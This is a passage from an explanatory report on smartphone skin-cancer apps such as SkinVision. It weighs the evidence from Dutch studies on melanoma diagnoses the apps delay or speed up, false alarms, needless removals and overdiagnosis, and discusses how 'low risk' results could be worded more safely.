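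A later study, *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* (Renzi, Whitaker and colleagues, 2016), avoided some of that by interviewing people who had not had a cancer diagnosis. The 62 participants lived in England, were aged 50 or over and had had a possible cancer symptom for at least three months. Seven had noticed a change in a mole. A man of 54 put off seeking help for a skin lesion because, he said, "I've seen this before". Others trusted an earlier test more than their own sense that something was wrong. However, a few people sought help sooner because of an earlier all-clear. Everyone interviewed had been chosen for having persistent symptoms, so the interviews explain why some people wait but cannot show how common waiting is.

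All of these people had been reassured by doctors and medical tests. Reassurance from an app may be less convincing. In the Dutch experiment, participants gave AI-only results an average trust score of 66 out of 100, compared with 77 for results also checked by a dermatologist. But an app gives users no chance to ask what would make the result wrong, and it can repeat the reassurance whenever they want it.

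The effect also matters when the result is correct. The example tool clears 7,761 harmless moles, and some of the people who had them checked will later develop a melanoma, in the same spot or elsewhere. If the earlier result makes them slower to act, the tool will have contributed to a delay that would not appear as a false negative in an accuracy study.

### Why documented cases are a poor guide

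An ideal case report would include the photograph, the app's or chatbot's answer, the date, the user's decision and the later histopathology. Few people would have all of these. A patient may have deleted the app or forgotten the result by the time of diagnosis, and a doctor has little reason to ask about it. Even a complete record would not show whether the patient would have seen a doctor sooner without the software.

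Some accounts show only part of the sequence from false reassurance by AI to a delayed melanoma diagnosis. The person who skipped the GP during AIM HIGH acted on a "low risk" result, but the lesion may well have been harmless. In Lynch's test, two chatbots advised no treatment or follow-up for a patient with a thin melanoma, but nobody relied on that advice. Natalie Killian, the app user in the Woman & Home story, was diagnosed late with skin cancer, but the false reassurance came from her doctor.

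Dermatologists in focus groups run by Sangers and colleagues expected false negatives to make patients wait longer before seeing a doctor. The 2026 review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* also raises the concern that false reassurance "may delay care". The risk is plausible, but expert opinion is weaker evidence than documented cases, and neither source measures how often these delays happen.

Linking app results to pathology records would be a better way to find cases. The Dutch SPOT trial, which randomly gave people access to SkinVision's app or withheld it for a year, plans to do this with the national pathology database. Its entry in the trial register Onderzoek met Mensen lists the proportion of melanomas the app missed within two years as an outcome. This would show how many people the app had wrongly cleared. The researchers would also need to know when each person first saw a doctor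 to learn whether the app delayed their diagnosis.

### What a delay costs

A delay does more harm the faster the tumour grows down into the skin. Suppose the woman with the patch on her calf has a superficial spreading melanoma that is 0.5 mm thick when the app rates it low risk, and that it thickens by 0.1 mm a month. After eight months it is 1.3 mm thick. A nodular melanoma that starts at the same thickness but gains 0.5 mm a month reaches 1 mm after one month, 2 mm after three and 4.5 mm after eight.

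Those growth rates are only illustrative, and real tumours vary widely. The period when surgery is most likely to cure a nodular melanoma may last only weeks or months. Advice to check the mole again in six months could therefore be disastrous if the tumour is nodular, though it could do little harm if it is a slow superficial spreading one. An app that missed the melanoma cannot identify its type.

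The survival figures for thin and thick tumours come from different patients, so they do not measure the effect of a particular delay. Some melanomas spread before anyone could have noticed them.

Comparing how long patients delayed with how thick their tumours were can show a weak link, or none, even if waiting made every tumour thicker, because melanomas grow at different rates. Suppose one person notices a growing nodular melanoma and sees a doctor after four months, when it has gained 2 mm. Another ignores a superficial spreading melanoma for a year and it gains 1.2 mm, so the person who waited three times as long has the thinner tumour.

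Fast-growing tumours often alarm patients sooner, so short delays and thick tumours can go together. Patients may also misremember when they first noticed a spot, and the time before they noticed it does not count as delay. A weak average link between delay and thickness can therefore hide a large effect on the minority with fast-growing tumours, so it does not mean that waiting is safe.

The rapid growth that makes nodular melanoma dangerous may also limit how long false reassurance lasts, because a lump that doubles in size is hard to ignore even after a "low risk" result. This protects users only if they treat the change as a reason to see a doctor. If they scan the lump again and get another "low risk" result, they may wait even longer.

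### Melanomas delayed and melanomas found sooner

The tool's overall effect depends on how many melanomas it delays and how many it brings to a doctor sooner. In the 10,000-mole example, the tool flags 40 of the 50 melanomas and rates the other ten "low risk". Suppose that 60 percent of people with a melanoma would have seen a doctor without the tool. Suppose also that 54 percent of this group stay home after a wrong "low risk" result, and that 80 percent of the remaining people see a doctor after a flag.

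Of the ten people the tool wrongly clears, six would have seen a doctor. About three of them now stay home (6 × 0.54 = 3.2). The other four would have stayed home anyway, so the result changes nothing for them at first. Of the 40 people the tool flags, 24 would have seen a doctor anyway and 16 would not. About 13 of those 16 now go (16 × 0.8 = 12.8). The tool therefore delays the diagnosis of about three melanomas and speeds up the diagnosis of about 13.

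The balance depends heavily on how many people would have gone without the tool. Let h be that share, S the sensitivity, s the share of wrongly cleared people who stay home and g the share of newly prompted people who go. For every melanoma among the users, the tool delays (1 − S) × h × s and finds S × (1 − h) × g sooner. The two are equal when

h = S × g / (S × g + (1 − S) × s).

With the example's numbers, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.108), or about 86 percent. If more than 86 percent of people with a melanoma would have seen a doctor anyway, the tool delays more melanoma diagnoses than it speeds up.

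The next table changes one assumption at a time. The middle two columns keep the share who would have gone anyway at 60 percent:

| Assumption changed | Melanomas delayed | Melanomas found sooner | Delays outnumber gains above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 | 86% |
| 90% of wrongly cleared people stay home, as in SkinVision's calculator | 5 | 13 | 78% |
| 66% of newly prompted people go, as in the worse French group | 3 | 11 | 83% |
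| The tool catches 90% of melanomas | 2 | 14 | 93% |
| The tool catches 50% of melanomas | 8 | 8 | 60% |

Sensitivity matters most, because a tool that catches half of all melanomas delays as many diagnoses as it speeds up. The chatbots in the March 2026 test caught roughly half of skin cancers.

The AIM HIGH patients are at the other extreme because all of them had already contacted their GP. For them, h is 100 percent, and the tool cannot bring in anyone who was not already going to a doctor. In the example, it would delay the diagnosis of about five melanomas (10 × 0.54) and speed up none. Its only benefit would be about 4,200 fewer needless visits (7,761 × 0.54), or roughly 780 for each delayed diagnosis.

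That could still be worthwhile if a missed melanoma is as bad as 200 needless visits. In the higher-risk group, where 3 percent of lesions are melanomas, the tool would save only about 126 visits for each delayed melanoma, so at the same ratio it would do more harm than good. A practice that offers an app to people who are already asking for an appointment should therefore judge it by the visits it saves and not count on earlier diagnosis. The app could also ask users whether they have an appointment and, if so, tell them to keep it.

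The SPOT trial comes closest to testing the calculation. Within a year, according to Wakkee, doctors found melanoma in 31 of 11,473 people with access to the app and 24 of 7,536 people without it. The median melanoma thickness was 0.5 mm in people with access and 0.65 mm in those without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.55).

Even if the example's assumptions were right, the app would have delayed about two of 31 melanomas and found eight sooner, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss. The participants were also probably closer to 86 percent than the example assumes. They were nearly three times as likely to have a cancer or precancer diagnosed as people who ignored the invitation, and the researchers told the control group to see a GP about any lesion that worried them. According to MDedge, Wakkee thinks this may have prompted people without the app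 to get checked.

The one-year results would also miss the worst delays, because a melanoma that the app wrongly cleared and the user then ignored for more than a year would not be among the 31. The rate of melanoma was slightly lower with the app (0.27 against 0.32 percent). A few long delays would produce such a difference, but chance explains it at least as well. Longer follow-up should help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison will become less clear because both groups got the app in the trial's second phase.

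### What the calculation leaves out

Counting melanomas gives a two-week delay the same weight as a two-year delay. If the three delayed melanomas each lost eight months and the 13 found sooner each gained two, the 24 months lost would nearly equal the 26 gained. Months are also a crude measure, because losing three months on a nodular melanoma may matter more than gaining a year on one that was barely growing.

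The calculation also assumes that the melanomas the tool clears worry people as much as the ones it flags. But people and the tool both tend to overlook pale and early melanomas. Suppose people would have seen a doctor anyway for 65 percent of the flagged melanomas and 40 percent of the cleared ones, which still averages 60 percent overall. The tool would then delay the diagnosis of two melanomas instead of three and lead to earlier diagnosis of 11 instead of 13.

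Seeing a doctor does not guarantee a diagnosis either. NVDV puts GPs' sensitivity for skin cancer at about 40 percent. *Screeningsapp voor de herkenning van huidkanker* (Oosterhoff, Kilic and Coenjaerts, 2025), a report from the Dutch public health institute, gives a range of 25 to 91 percent, depending on the GP's experience. If GPs recognised 40 percent of the melanomas in the example, the app would delay about one diagnosis and speed up five. The break-even point would stay at 86 percent, because the melanomas GPs missed would reduce both numbers by the same proportion. But a flag from the app might make a GP look more carefully, and a patient cleared by both the app and the GP might wait even longer before going back.

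Some of the 13 melanomas found sooner might never have harmed anyone, and removing those would be surgery with no benefit. The example also covers only one check per person. Someone who uses the app for ten years will get many reassuring results, and nobody has measured how long they would then wait before having a changing mole examined.

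## False alarms, anxiety and extra care

In the 10,000-mole example, the tool flags 2,189 harmless moles. Some of the people who photographed them will ignore the flag, but most will probably see a GP, who may reassure them, refer them or remove the mole. Two large Dutch studies of SkinVision's app, both by Wakkee's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, used insurance claims to measure how much extra care followed and how much cancer was diagnosed.

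### Claims by people who chose to use the app

In 2019 the Dutch insurer CZ offered the app free to 2.2 million adults. About 48,000 installed it, and 20,777, fewer than one in a hundred of those invited, got at least one usable result. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* compares 18,960 of these users with 56,880 people who did not use the app. The researchers matched three controls to each user by age, sex, socio-economic status, area, other illnesses and previous skin cancer, then counted dermatology claims over the year after the offer:

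| In the first year | App users | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| People with a claim for cancer or precancer | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| People with a claim for a benign lesion | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| People with a claim for an unrelated skin problem | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Biopsies and removals by GPs, per 1,000 people | 75 | 34 |
| Hospital removals of benign lesions, per 1,000 people | 20 | 5 |
| Hospital removals of cancers and precancers, per 1,000 people | 35 | 20 |

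For every 1,000 people, 14 more users than controls had a claim for a cancer or precancer, and 42 more had a claim for a benign lesion, a ratio of one to three. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the example tool's 55 false alarms per melanoma, because the claims cover every type of skin cancer. About a third of the extra cancer and precancer claims were for precancers such as actinic keratosis, which the researchers consider less important to find early. The claims data also exclude GP visits, and so exclude false alarms that ended with a GP's reassurance.

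Users' dermatology care cost an average of €64.97 in the year, against €43.09 for controls. The researchers put the cost of each extra cancer or precancer found at €2,567 and attributed €1,843 of that to benign lesions, but their formula for the €1,843 also includes the price of the app. Based on their average costs per person, benign lesions would account for only about €730, the cancers and precancers for about €720, and the app, at roughly €16 per user, for the remaining €1,110 or so. An insurer could therefore lower the cost per diagnosis considerably by negotiating a better price for the app. The full cost to the health system was higher than €2,567, because the calculation left out GP visits and the extra removals by GPs.

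The main weakness of the study is that users chose to download the app. Matching can balance age and medical history, but not how worried people are about a particular mole. The similar rates of unrelated claims, such as those for varicose veins, show that users were not simply people who see dermatologists often, but they don't rule out that users were more anxious about their moles. As MDedge reported, Wakkee acknowledged at the cancer congress that some users were simply anxious about their skin.

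### People told only "low risk"

The cohort study is also the largest check so far on false reassurance. Of the 18,960 users, 11,919 received only "low risk" results. In the first year, 2.78 percent of this group had a claim for skin cancer, compared with 2.59 percent of their 35,757 matched controls. Chance could easily explain this small difference, but the group's rate should have been lower than the controls' if "low risk" results had kept many people with cancer away from doctors for the whole year.

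The study found no fall in diagnoses within a year, but it cannot rule out delays. The researchers counted only whether a person had a claim during the year, so a cancer treated ten months after a wrong "low risk" result counts the same as one treated after ten days. If the woman with the patch on her calf had been in the study, it would not have detected her eight-month delay.

The claims also don't record cancer type or stage, so a melanoma that had grown from 0.5 to 3 mm while the patient waited would look the same as a small basal cell carcinoma. They don't identify the lesion either. A user could photograph a melanoma on the arm, get a "low risk" result, and then have a claim for a basal cell carcinoma on the nose. The study would count that person as diagnosed even though the melanoma was still undiagnosed and growing.

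Melanomas are also too rare to affect the total much. In the randomised SPOT trial, about one in ten people with skin cancer had a melanoma. If the same was true here, about 34 of the 331 "low risk" users with a skin cancer claim had one. If another five melanomas had gone undiagnosed all year, finding them would have raised the rate only from 2.78 to 2.82 percent. That difference is smaller than the study's margin of error, whose lower limit corresponds to about 20 fewer "low risk" users with a skin cancer claim than the controls' rate would predict.

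Extra care may also have hidden some missed diagnoses. The "low risk" users had about twice as many benign claims as their controls, so doctors were examining more of their skin and may have found cancers the users had never photographed. Those cancers would offset cancers that went undiagnosed because of a "low risk" result. Teledermatologists had also reviewed all the photographs and corrected some results, so the subgroup provides less evidence about how software performs alone.

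Among app users who had already had skin cancer or a precancer, the odds of a skin cancer claim were 17 percent lower than among similar controls. An editorial by Venkatesh and colleagues mistakenly applies this result to all app users, who had more such claims than controls. Reassurance from the app may have replaced some check-ups in this high-risk group. But these users also had 27 percent lower odds of unrelated dermatology claims, which suggests that they saw dermatologists less often in general. It is unclear from the data which explanation is correct.

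### The randomised trial

The SPOT trial avoided the problem of self-selected users by assigning access at random. Between August and December 2021 the researchers recruited 19,009 people insured with DSW, a non-profit insurer in the Rotterdam region. They gave three in five of them free access to the app for a year, and the others received usual care. Everyone knew which group they were in. The results come from the preprint *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* (November 2025), from Wakkee's slides and from MDedge's congress report:

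| Within 12 months | Access to the app | No access | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% | Yes (p = 0.10) |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | Yes (p = 0.68) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0.45% | 0.3% | Possibly (p = 0.07) |
| Claims for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Mean cost per person | €63 | €47 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |

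The researchers had expected the app to reduce unnecessary care. In the trial register Onderzoek met mensen, they predicted that people with access would have more skin cancer diagnoses and fewer benign claims. Instead, benign claims were about 50 percent more common among people with access. SkinVision says one of its aims is to prevent unnecessary consultations.

For every 10,000 people offered the app, about 130 more had a claim for a benign lesion and about 40 more had a skin cancer diagnosed, though the second figure could be anywhere from 7 fewer to 85 more. Squamous cell carcinoma accounts for about 17 of the 40, more than either basal cell carcinoma or melanoma. If the 40 extra cancers are real, each cost about €4,000 (€16 × 10,000 / 40). The cohort's €2,567 is not directly comparable because it counts precancers as successes.

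The trial was far too small to show whether the app changes how many melanomas are found. There were only 55 cases in all, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 fewer melanomas found per 10,000 people with the app, which would be alarming, to about 11 more, which would be a strong argument for the app.

SkinVision and DSW funded the trial through a grant that the register lists as unrestricted, and the preprint describes the study as initiated and designed by the investigators. The main results were unfavourable to SkinVision, so its funding probably did not produce them. The funding is more reason for caution about interpretations that favour the app, including Wakkee's explanation for the lack of benefit.

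### How much of the extra care did the app cause?

Wakkee's explanation is that taking part motivated the control group to have worrying lesions checked. Over the year, 6.7 percent of participants were diagnosed with a cancer or precancer, compared with 2.4 percent of the people who ignored the invitation. Some of this gap must come from who signed up, since people who already had a suspicious spot had more reason to join. The rest may come from the trial's advice to see a GP about any worrying lesion.

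If the advice did prompt controls to see a doctor, it reduced the difference in cancers between the groups, and the app may do more good among people who get no such advice. But the advice probably reduced the difference in benign claims too, because most controls who went to a doctor with worrying spots had harmless ones. The explanation therefore gives no reason to expect a better balance of benefit and harm from the app among people without the advice. The researchers have not reported how many controls saw a GP because of the trial.

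App users in the cohort had about 3.5 times the controls' rate of benign claims. In the trial, people with access to the app had only 1.5 times the rate of those without it. Random assignment spread anxious people evenly between the trial's groups, so much of the difference in the cohort probably reflects who chose to use the app rather than worry the app caused. The trial's figure may understate the effect on actual users, however, because it includes everyone offered the app, whether or not they opened it.

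The extra benign claims among the cohort's "low risk" users fit this picture, because the app had not flagged any of their lesions. Some had good reason to see a doctor anyway, since nearly one in five of the algorithm's low-risk ratings were for lesions with symptoms. Others may have downloaded the app because they were already worried, and stayed worried after a low-risk rating.

### Anxiety after a false alarm

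People often arrive at a skin check already afraid. *Factors influencing participation among melanoma screening attenders* surveyed 4,146 people who came to voluntary screening clinics in the south of the Netherlands in June 1993. Fear of having skin cancer was an important reason for coming for 27 percent, and 71 percent wanted a doctor to look at a particular lesion. A survey that found high anxiety among app users would therefore not show that the app had caused it. To show that it had, researchers would have to measure anxiety before users took the photograph or assign the app at random.

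*Effect of a Skin Self-monitoring Smartphone Application on Time to Physician Consultation* (Walter, Pannebakker and colleagues, 2020) was a randomized trial of 238 patients at increased risk of melanoma from 12 English general practices. Half received an app that reminded them each month to check and photograph their skin. Over the following year, the groups differed by 0.12 points on a melanoma worry scale from 4 to 17, and their general anxiety scores were nearly identical. Only about half the participants returned each questionnaire, so the trial could have missed distress among people who dropped out.

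The trial suggests that regular self-checking does not make people much more anxious. It could not measure the effect of a wrong "high risk" result, because the app had no classifier and never told anyone that a mole was high risk.

Studies of skin checks by clinicians are slightly more relevant, because some of those checks raise false alarms. *Screening for Skin Cancer*, the evidence review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, found little research on lasting psychological harm. In one study of 187 people, anxiety and depression scores were in the normal range five and eight months after a skin examination by primary care providers. However, people examined by a clinician can ask questions straight away, while someone flagged by an app may wait days or weeks for an appointment. The study would also have missed anxiety that lasted only a fortnight, because it measured anxiety only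 after five months.

The Basel study of SkinVision's app did not measure how patients react to a flag, because Jahn and colleagues kept the app's results from both patients and dermatologists. They explained that the very high number of false positives might have biased the answers to their questionnaire, which was a sensible concern for a survey of attitudes. The app flagged about two lesions per patient, so the study could have measured the reaction to false alarms directly if patients had seen the results.

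The evidence suggests that skin checks cause little lasting anxiety in most people. No one has measured how much short-term distress a wrong result from a classifier causes. How long people wait to see a doctor probably matters a great deal, so a tool that flags many harmless moles will do more harm where appointments are scarce.

A false alarm can also contribute to later false reassurance. When a GP tells someone that a flagged mole is harmless, that all-clear may make them slower to return, as the research on other cancers described earlier found for some people. They may also trust the app less the next time it flags something, even if it is right. Neither Dutch study has yet followed people long enough to detect either effect.

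### Needless removals

The cohort gives the best available count of extra surgery. Per 1,000 people, hospital dermatologists removed about 15 more benign lesions among users than among controls, and about 15 more cancers and precancers. That is a reasonable yield compared with the roughly eight moles removed per melanoma that the researchers cite for ordinary practice, although that ratio leaves out other skin cancers.

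GPs also carried out about 41 extra biopsies and removals per 1,000 users, and the claims do not show what those lesions were. If most were harmless, the overall yield would be much lower than the hospital figures suggest. As with the other cohort figures, some of the difference reflects worried people choosing the app. But the trial's preprint also reports more surgical procedures among people with access to the app, so the app probably caused at least some of the increase.

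Jahn and colleagues warned that the app's flags "would have led to a clinically harmful number of unnecessary excisions", but that would be true only if doctors cut out every flagged lesion. A dermatologist and two other AI systems all cleared 193 of the 224 lesions the app flagged, and a patient who showed one of those 193 to a dermatologist would probably not have had it removed. Unnecessary excision is more likely with a less experienced doctor who cannot confidently overrule the app.

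Most removals are minor, but they can leave scars. In a small German study cited by the Task Force's review, 27 patients rated the appearance of four of 56 biopsy sites (7 percent) as poor after six months. The Lown Institute's *Is overdiagnosis behind the increase in melanoma cases?* lists infection as another possible complication.

One biopsy also tends to lead to more. Healio's *Skin screenings may lead to increased biopsy rates, melanoma overdiagnosis* (2022) describes a study of 38,682 people aged 40 to 69 in Queensland, Australia. Those who had a biopsy in the first year had later biopsies at 2.6 times the rate of those who did not. Some of them had more suspicious moles, but doctors are also likely to pay closer attention to a person with a biopsy on record.

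Even when specialists do it, closer checking can lead to more removals without finding more melanomas. Wakkee's slides summarise a randomised trial of 3D whole-body photography in high-risk patients. Doctors removed or biopsied an average of 2.01 benign lesions per patient in the photography group and 1.39 in the control group. They found 24 melanomas in the photography group and 43 in the control group.

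### Melanomas that would never have done harm

In overdiagnosis, unlike a false alarm, the pathologist correctly identifies melanoma, but the cancer would never have harmed the patient. Doctors cannot tell which melanomas would never cause harm, so they treat them all. Researchers can only estimate how many people are overdiagnosed by comparing populations.

In *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA*, Adamson, Naik and colleagues calculated the lifetime risk of a melanoma diagnosis in the United States from 1975 to 2018. They adjusted for longer lives and changes in risk factors, and treated the remaining increase as overdiagnosis. By this method, overdiagnosis accounted for about 83,000 melanoma diagnoses among white Americans in 2018. For melanoma in situ, which has not grown below the top layer of the skin, it accounted for 89 percent of cases in white men and 85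 percent in white women.

These estimates depend on the adjustment for risk factors. If sunburn and tanning raised the true rate of melanoma by more than the researchers allowed, some of the increase they called overdiagnosis was real disease. An earlier study led by Adamson used Black Americans as the comparison group and estimated that around 60 percent of melanomas in white people were overdiagnosed. In Dermatology Times' *Melanoma overdiagnosis rising among white patients*, Adamson acknowledged the limits of that comparison and said that several methods are needed to get close to the true figure.

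In the Queensland study, which followed individuals, people who had had a skin check in the three years before it began were diagnosed with 29 percent more melanomas over the next several years than people who had not, after adjustment for known risk factors. Whiteman, one of the researchers, said in The Medical Republic's *Screening linked to melanoma overdiagnosis* that up to 29 percent of the melanomas found at skin checks might never have come to light otherwise. But the share works out to about 22 percent, because 29 extra melanomas for every 100 among unscreened people make up 29 of 129. Even that may be too high, since some of the extra melanomas could have caused symptoms after the study ended, and people at higher risk are more likely to seek checks.

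No study has measured overdiagnosis caused by a mole-checking app. The SPOT trial did not show a surge in melanoma diagnoses, but it had too few cases to rule out a modest increase. In principle, apps could contribute to overdiagnosis by prompting people to see a doctor about flat, unchanging moles they would not otherwise have had examined. Melanomas found this way are more likely to be harmless than those that bleed or grow.

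Overdiagnosis can shrink the tool's benefit without any change in its accuracy. In the earlier example, the tool speeds up the diagnosis of about 13 melanomas and delays about three. If half of the 13 would never have caused harm, and all three of the delayed ones would have, the tool helps six or seven people and harms three. The break-even share of people with melanoma who would have gone to a doctor anyway then falls from 86 to about 75 percent. Assuming that all three delayed melanomas would have caused harm is pessimistic, because some of them would also be harmless.

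Mahama and colleagues, in research reported by MDedge, noted that screening may cause psychological harm because many or most of the early melanomas it finds will not progress. People diagnosed with these melanomas still have surgery, follow-up appointments and the fear that comes with a cancer diagnosis. The researchers suggested that dermatologists emphasise how good the outlook is at the earliest stage.

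### Are the extra visits worth it?

Supporters of these apps can fairly point out that every method of finding cancer early produces some false alarms. The cohort's researchers compare the app with national screening programmes for other cancers, which health services accept despite their false positives. They also cite a US estimate of $2,346 for each additional skin cancer or precancer found in full-body examinations by dermatologists, close to the app's €2,567. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the extra spending on the app led to more diagnoses, probably through better access, and that this supports using such apps where access is the main barrier.

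If one missed melanoma is as bad as 200 needless visits, the ratio used earlier, even a modest gain would justify many false alarms. Suppose the app led to 11 more melanoma diagnoses per 10,000 people, the upper limit in the SPOT trial. For each extra melanoma, about 12 more people would have a claim for a benign lesion. Including uncounted GP visits might multiply that number several times, but the benefit could still outweigh the harm, provided that most of the melanomas were dangerous.

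However, the trial found no such gain. The observed rate of melanoma was slightly lower with the app, and the overall increase in skin cancer could be due to chance. The cohort's extra diagnoses came from people who had chosen to use the app and might have seen a doctor anyway. The extra visits are well established, but researchers have not yet shown the earlier detection that would justify them. A funder would therefore be paying for an unproven benefit unless longer follow-up shows that the app leads to earlier detection.

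The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2023) judged the evidence insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of skin examinations by doctors for people without symptoms. HealthDay's *Dermatologist-performed skin cancer screening has low melanoma detection rate* (2026) reports that 3,127 full-body checks of university employees and their spouses in Miami found few melanomas. Matching the cost per diagnosis of such checks is therefore a weak argument for an app, although people with a changing spot stand to gain more than people with no symptoms.

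Extra visits also take appointments from people who never use the app. Uptake in the cohort was low, so the effect was small, about 800 extra people with benign claims in a country of 17 million. If one in ten of the 2.2 million people invited had used the app and the pattern had stayed the same, about 9,300 extra people would have had benign claims.

Both research papers suggest offering the app to people at higher risk instead of to everyone. A larger share of its flags would then be correct. But app users in the cohort who had previously had skin cancer had fewer skin cancer claims than their controls, so a high-risk programme should check from the start that the app is not replacing regular examinations.

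Newer software may raise fewer false alarms. On its page *For Healthcare Professionals*, SkinVision now gives its specificity as 89 percent, against the 70 to 78 percent that the cohort study cites for the version it examined. Among the 10,000 example moles, raising specificity from 78 to 89 percent would halve the false alarms, from 2,189 to about 1,095. The 89 percent figure is the company's own, and people may still see a doctor after a "low risk" result, as many in the cohort did.

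According to ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen*, nearly 3,000 Dutch GPs can now build SkinVision's check into their practice software. Patients who use it through their GP, like those in the AIM HIGH pilot, already intend to seek care, so the app could reduce their visits even though it increased care among trial participants. Neither Dutch study tested the app in this setting.

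## Wording results, prompting referral and adding human review

A developer can change how many people see a doctor without changing the classifier. The wording of the result, the questions asked before it and any later review of the photograph by a dermatologist all affect what users do. Each of these choices has a drawback, usually extra visits or more staff time.

### Wording a "low risk" result

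Freeman and colleagues listed what earlier apps displayed for lesions they rated low risk:

| App | Result | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| SkinVision (2017) | "Not much to worry about" | Monitor for changes |
| SpotMole | Okay | See a doctor if still concerned |
| Mole Detective | Low risk | Monitor, no consultation needed |
| Dr Mole | Low risk | No specific action |

Mole Detective's advice was the most dangerous because it ruled out seeing a doctor, the one step that could correct a mistake. SpotMole left that option open only to people who were still concerned, after the word "okay" had given them a reason not to be. The phrase "not much to worry about" has the same problem.

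SkinVision has since changed its text. According to its *Instructions for Use* (2026), a user with a low-risk result and no symptoms sees a suggestion to set a reminder for a skin check within three months and a note that some spots change quickly. The instructions list specific warning signs only for users who have already reported symptoms. A SkinVision help page tells everyone which changes call for a doctor, but it also describes the app as a "first step toward peace of mind". Someone whose melanoma has no symptoms yet would have to find that page to learn what to watch for.

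A safer message for the example tool, which misses one melanoma in five, might read:

> We saw no signs of skin cancer in this photo, but that does not rule it out. We miss about 1 in 5 melanomas, and we checked only this spot. See a doctor, rather than scanning again, if the spot grows, changes colour or bleeds, or if it is still itchy or sore in four weeks. If it is a new lump that keeps growing, book an appointment this week. If you were already planning to see a doctor, still go.

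The message should state the miss rate because vaguer wording hides it. SkinVision's instructions give a sensitivity of over 90 percent for the three main skin cancers combined and warn that the app may "occasionally" miss one, but it could be missing close to one in ten. The rest of the message is safety-netting, which gives the changes to watch for, the time limit and the action to take. Bowel cancer patients whose doctors had explained the next steps were diagnosed months sooner than others, though that evidence comes from conversations with doctors, not text on a phone.

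A message that makes everyone more nervous would lead to many needless appointments. If everyone the example tool clears became equally more likely to book, doctors would see about 776 more harmless moles for each extra melanoma, far more than the 200 needless visits that the earlier examples weighed against one missed melanoma. Advice to book if a spot grows or bleeds should do better, because it mainly prompts people whose spots are changing. A developer could test this cheaply by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups, as Swain and colleagues did with simulated results, and comparing how many people would book now and how many would book if the spot grew.

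Wording matters for flagged lesions too. In interviews for *Accessible Melanoma Detection using Smartphones and Mobile Image Analysis* (2017), one participant called it "very scary" for a machine to tell someone they have skin cancer. Another wanted to know the result but did not want the app to state it directly, and a third wanted to see how the software had reached its conclusion. SkinVision's instructions tell users with a flagged lesion to see a doctor, preferably within four weeks, and stress that the result is not a diagnosis.

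Softening the message further could discourage people from seeing a doctor. SkinVision tells users in *Why did I get different results* that only one in three people with a high-risk rating end up needing treatment. The share was lower in the Dutch insurance cohort, where 9.1 percent of users with at least one high-risk rating had a claim for a cancer or precancer within a year, although the claims leave out some treatment by GPs. Giving the odds is honest and probably calms people, but it may also lead flagged users to think the visit can wait. The screen that gives the odds should therefore also give a date by which to see a doctor.

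### Prompting a visit but never clearing a mole

A tool could also urge some users to see a doctor but never tell anyone that a mole is low risk. In the earlier example, flags bring about 13 melanomas to a doctor sooner, while wrong "low risk" results delay about three. A tool that only gave flags would still get those 13 to a doctor sooner, and it would delay nobody if users drew no conclusion from the lack of a flag.

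One objection is that people will read the absence of a flag as an all-clear. They would have good reason to, because not getting a flag from the example tool cuts the odds of melanoma to about a quarter of what they were, exactly as a "low risk" result does. A user who knows that the tool flags suspicious moles can infer that an unflagged mole is less likely to be melanoma, whatever the wording.

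*Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes the nearest evidence, a Google study of a prototype that listed possible conditions and left users to decide what to do. These users were slightly more likely than people searching the web to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would. They evidently reached a verdict even though the prototype withheld one. But the list named harmless conditions, which may reassure people more than saying nothing, so the study tests the objection only indirectly.

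The design can still help if silence reassures fewer people than "low risk" does. If silence kept 27 percent of wrongly cleared people at home instead of 54 percent, the tool would delay one or two melanomas instead of three. Delays would then outnumber gains only if more than 92 percent of people with a melanoma would have seen a doctor anyway, compared with 86 percent for the ordinary tool.

When the app does not flag a mole, users should be advised to do whatever they would have done without the app, because a person who follows that advice loses nothing when the tool is wrong. The instruction "If this spot worries you, see a doctor" would send nearly everyone to a doctor if people followed it, and the classifier would then serve no purpose.

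One-sided output prevents fewer needless visits. Among 10,000 moles belonging to people who had already contacted their GP, the ordinary tool prevented about 4,200 needless appointments. A one-sided tool would prevent about half as many, under the 27 percent assumption, and the one-sided tool raises the same number of false alarms. It therefore suits a public campaign aimed at people who avoid doctors, but not a GP practice that wants shorter queues.

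Some apps leave out the classifier. Miiskin lets users track their moles but doesn't tell them whether they are at risk, and it advises people who notice changes to see a GP or dermatologist. This avoids false reassurance from a wrong result, but it doesn't prompt someone who has overlooked a change to seek care.

### Symptoms that override the photograph

A single photograph cannot show that a mole has grown or recently bled. After taking the picture, SkinVision users report whether the spot itches, bleeds, has changed or is infected. In the Dutch cohort, the algorithm rated 8,490 of 64,128 photographs (13.2 percent) low risk although the user had reported symptoms.

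According to SkinVision's instructions, these users receive a personal recommendation "in the coming days" rather than all being sent to a doctor at once. Yet the company's help page advises anyone whose spot changes, itches or bleeds to always consult a doctor. Applying that advice in the cohort would have raised the share of photographs leading to a referral from 23.5 to 36.8 percent. The study does not report how many of the spots with symptoms were cancers, so the benefit of the extra referrals is unknown.

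The software could respond to symptoms according to how worrying they are. Rapid growth or repeated bleeding should lead straight to a referral, whatever the photograph shows, while an itch could lead to advice to see a doctor if it lasts beyond a set time. SkinVision's *What to Expect from Your Skin Check Appointment* mentions a recommendation to see a doctor "if symptoms continue", which would be safer with a time limit.

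These questions should come before the camera opens, so that someone who reports rapid growth never sees a "low risk" result that the tool then has to correct. Asking first would also fit the instructions better, since they advise against photographing spots surrounded by bleeding or open sores. SkinVision also offers a questionnaire on personal risk, but the answers do not affect the result. A user who reports a previous melanoma gets the same "low risk" message as anyone else, and has to remember the separate advice that people at higher risk should have any worrying spot examined.

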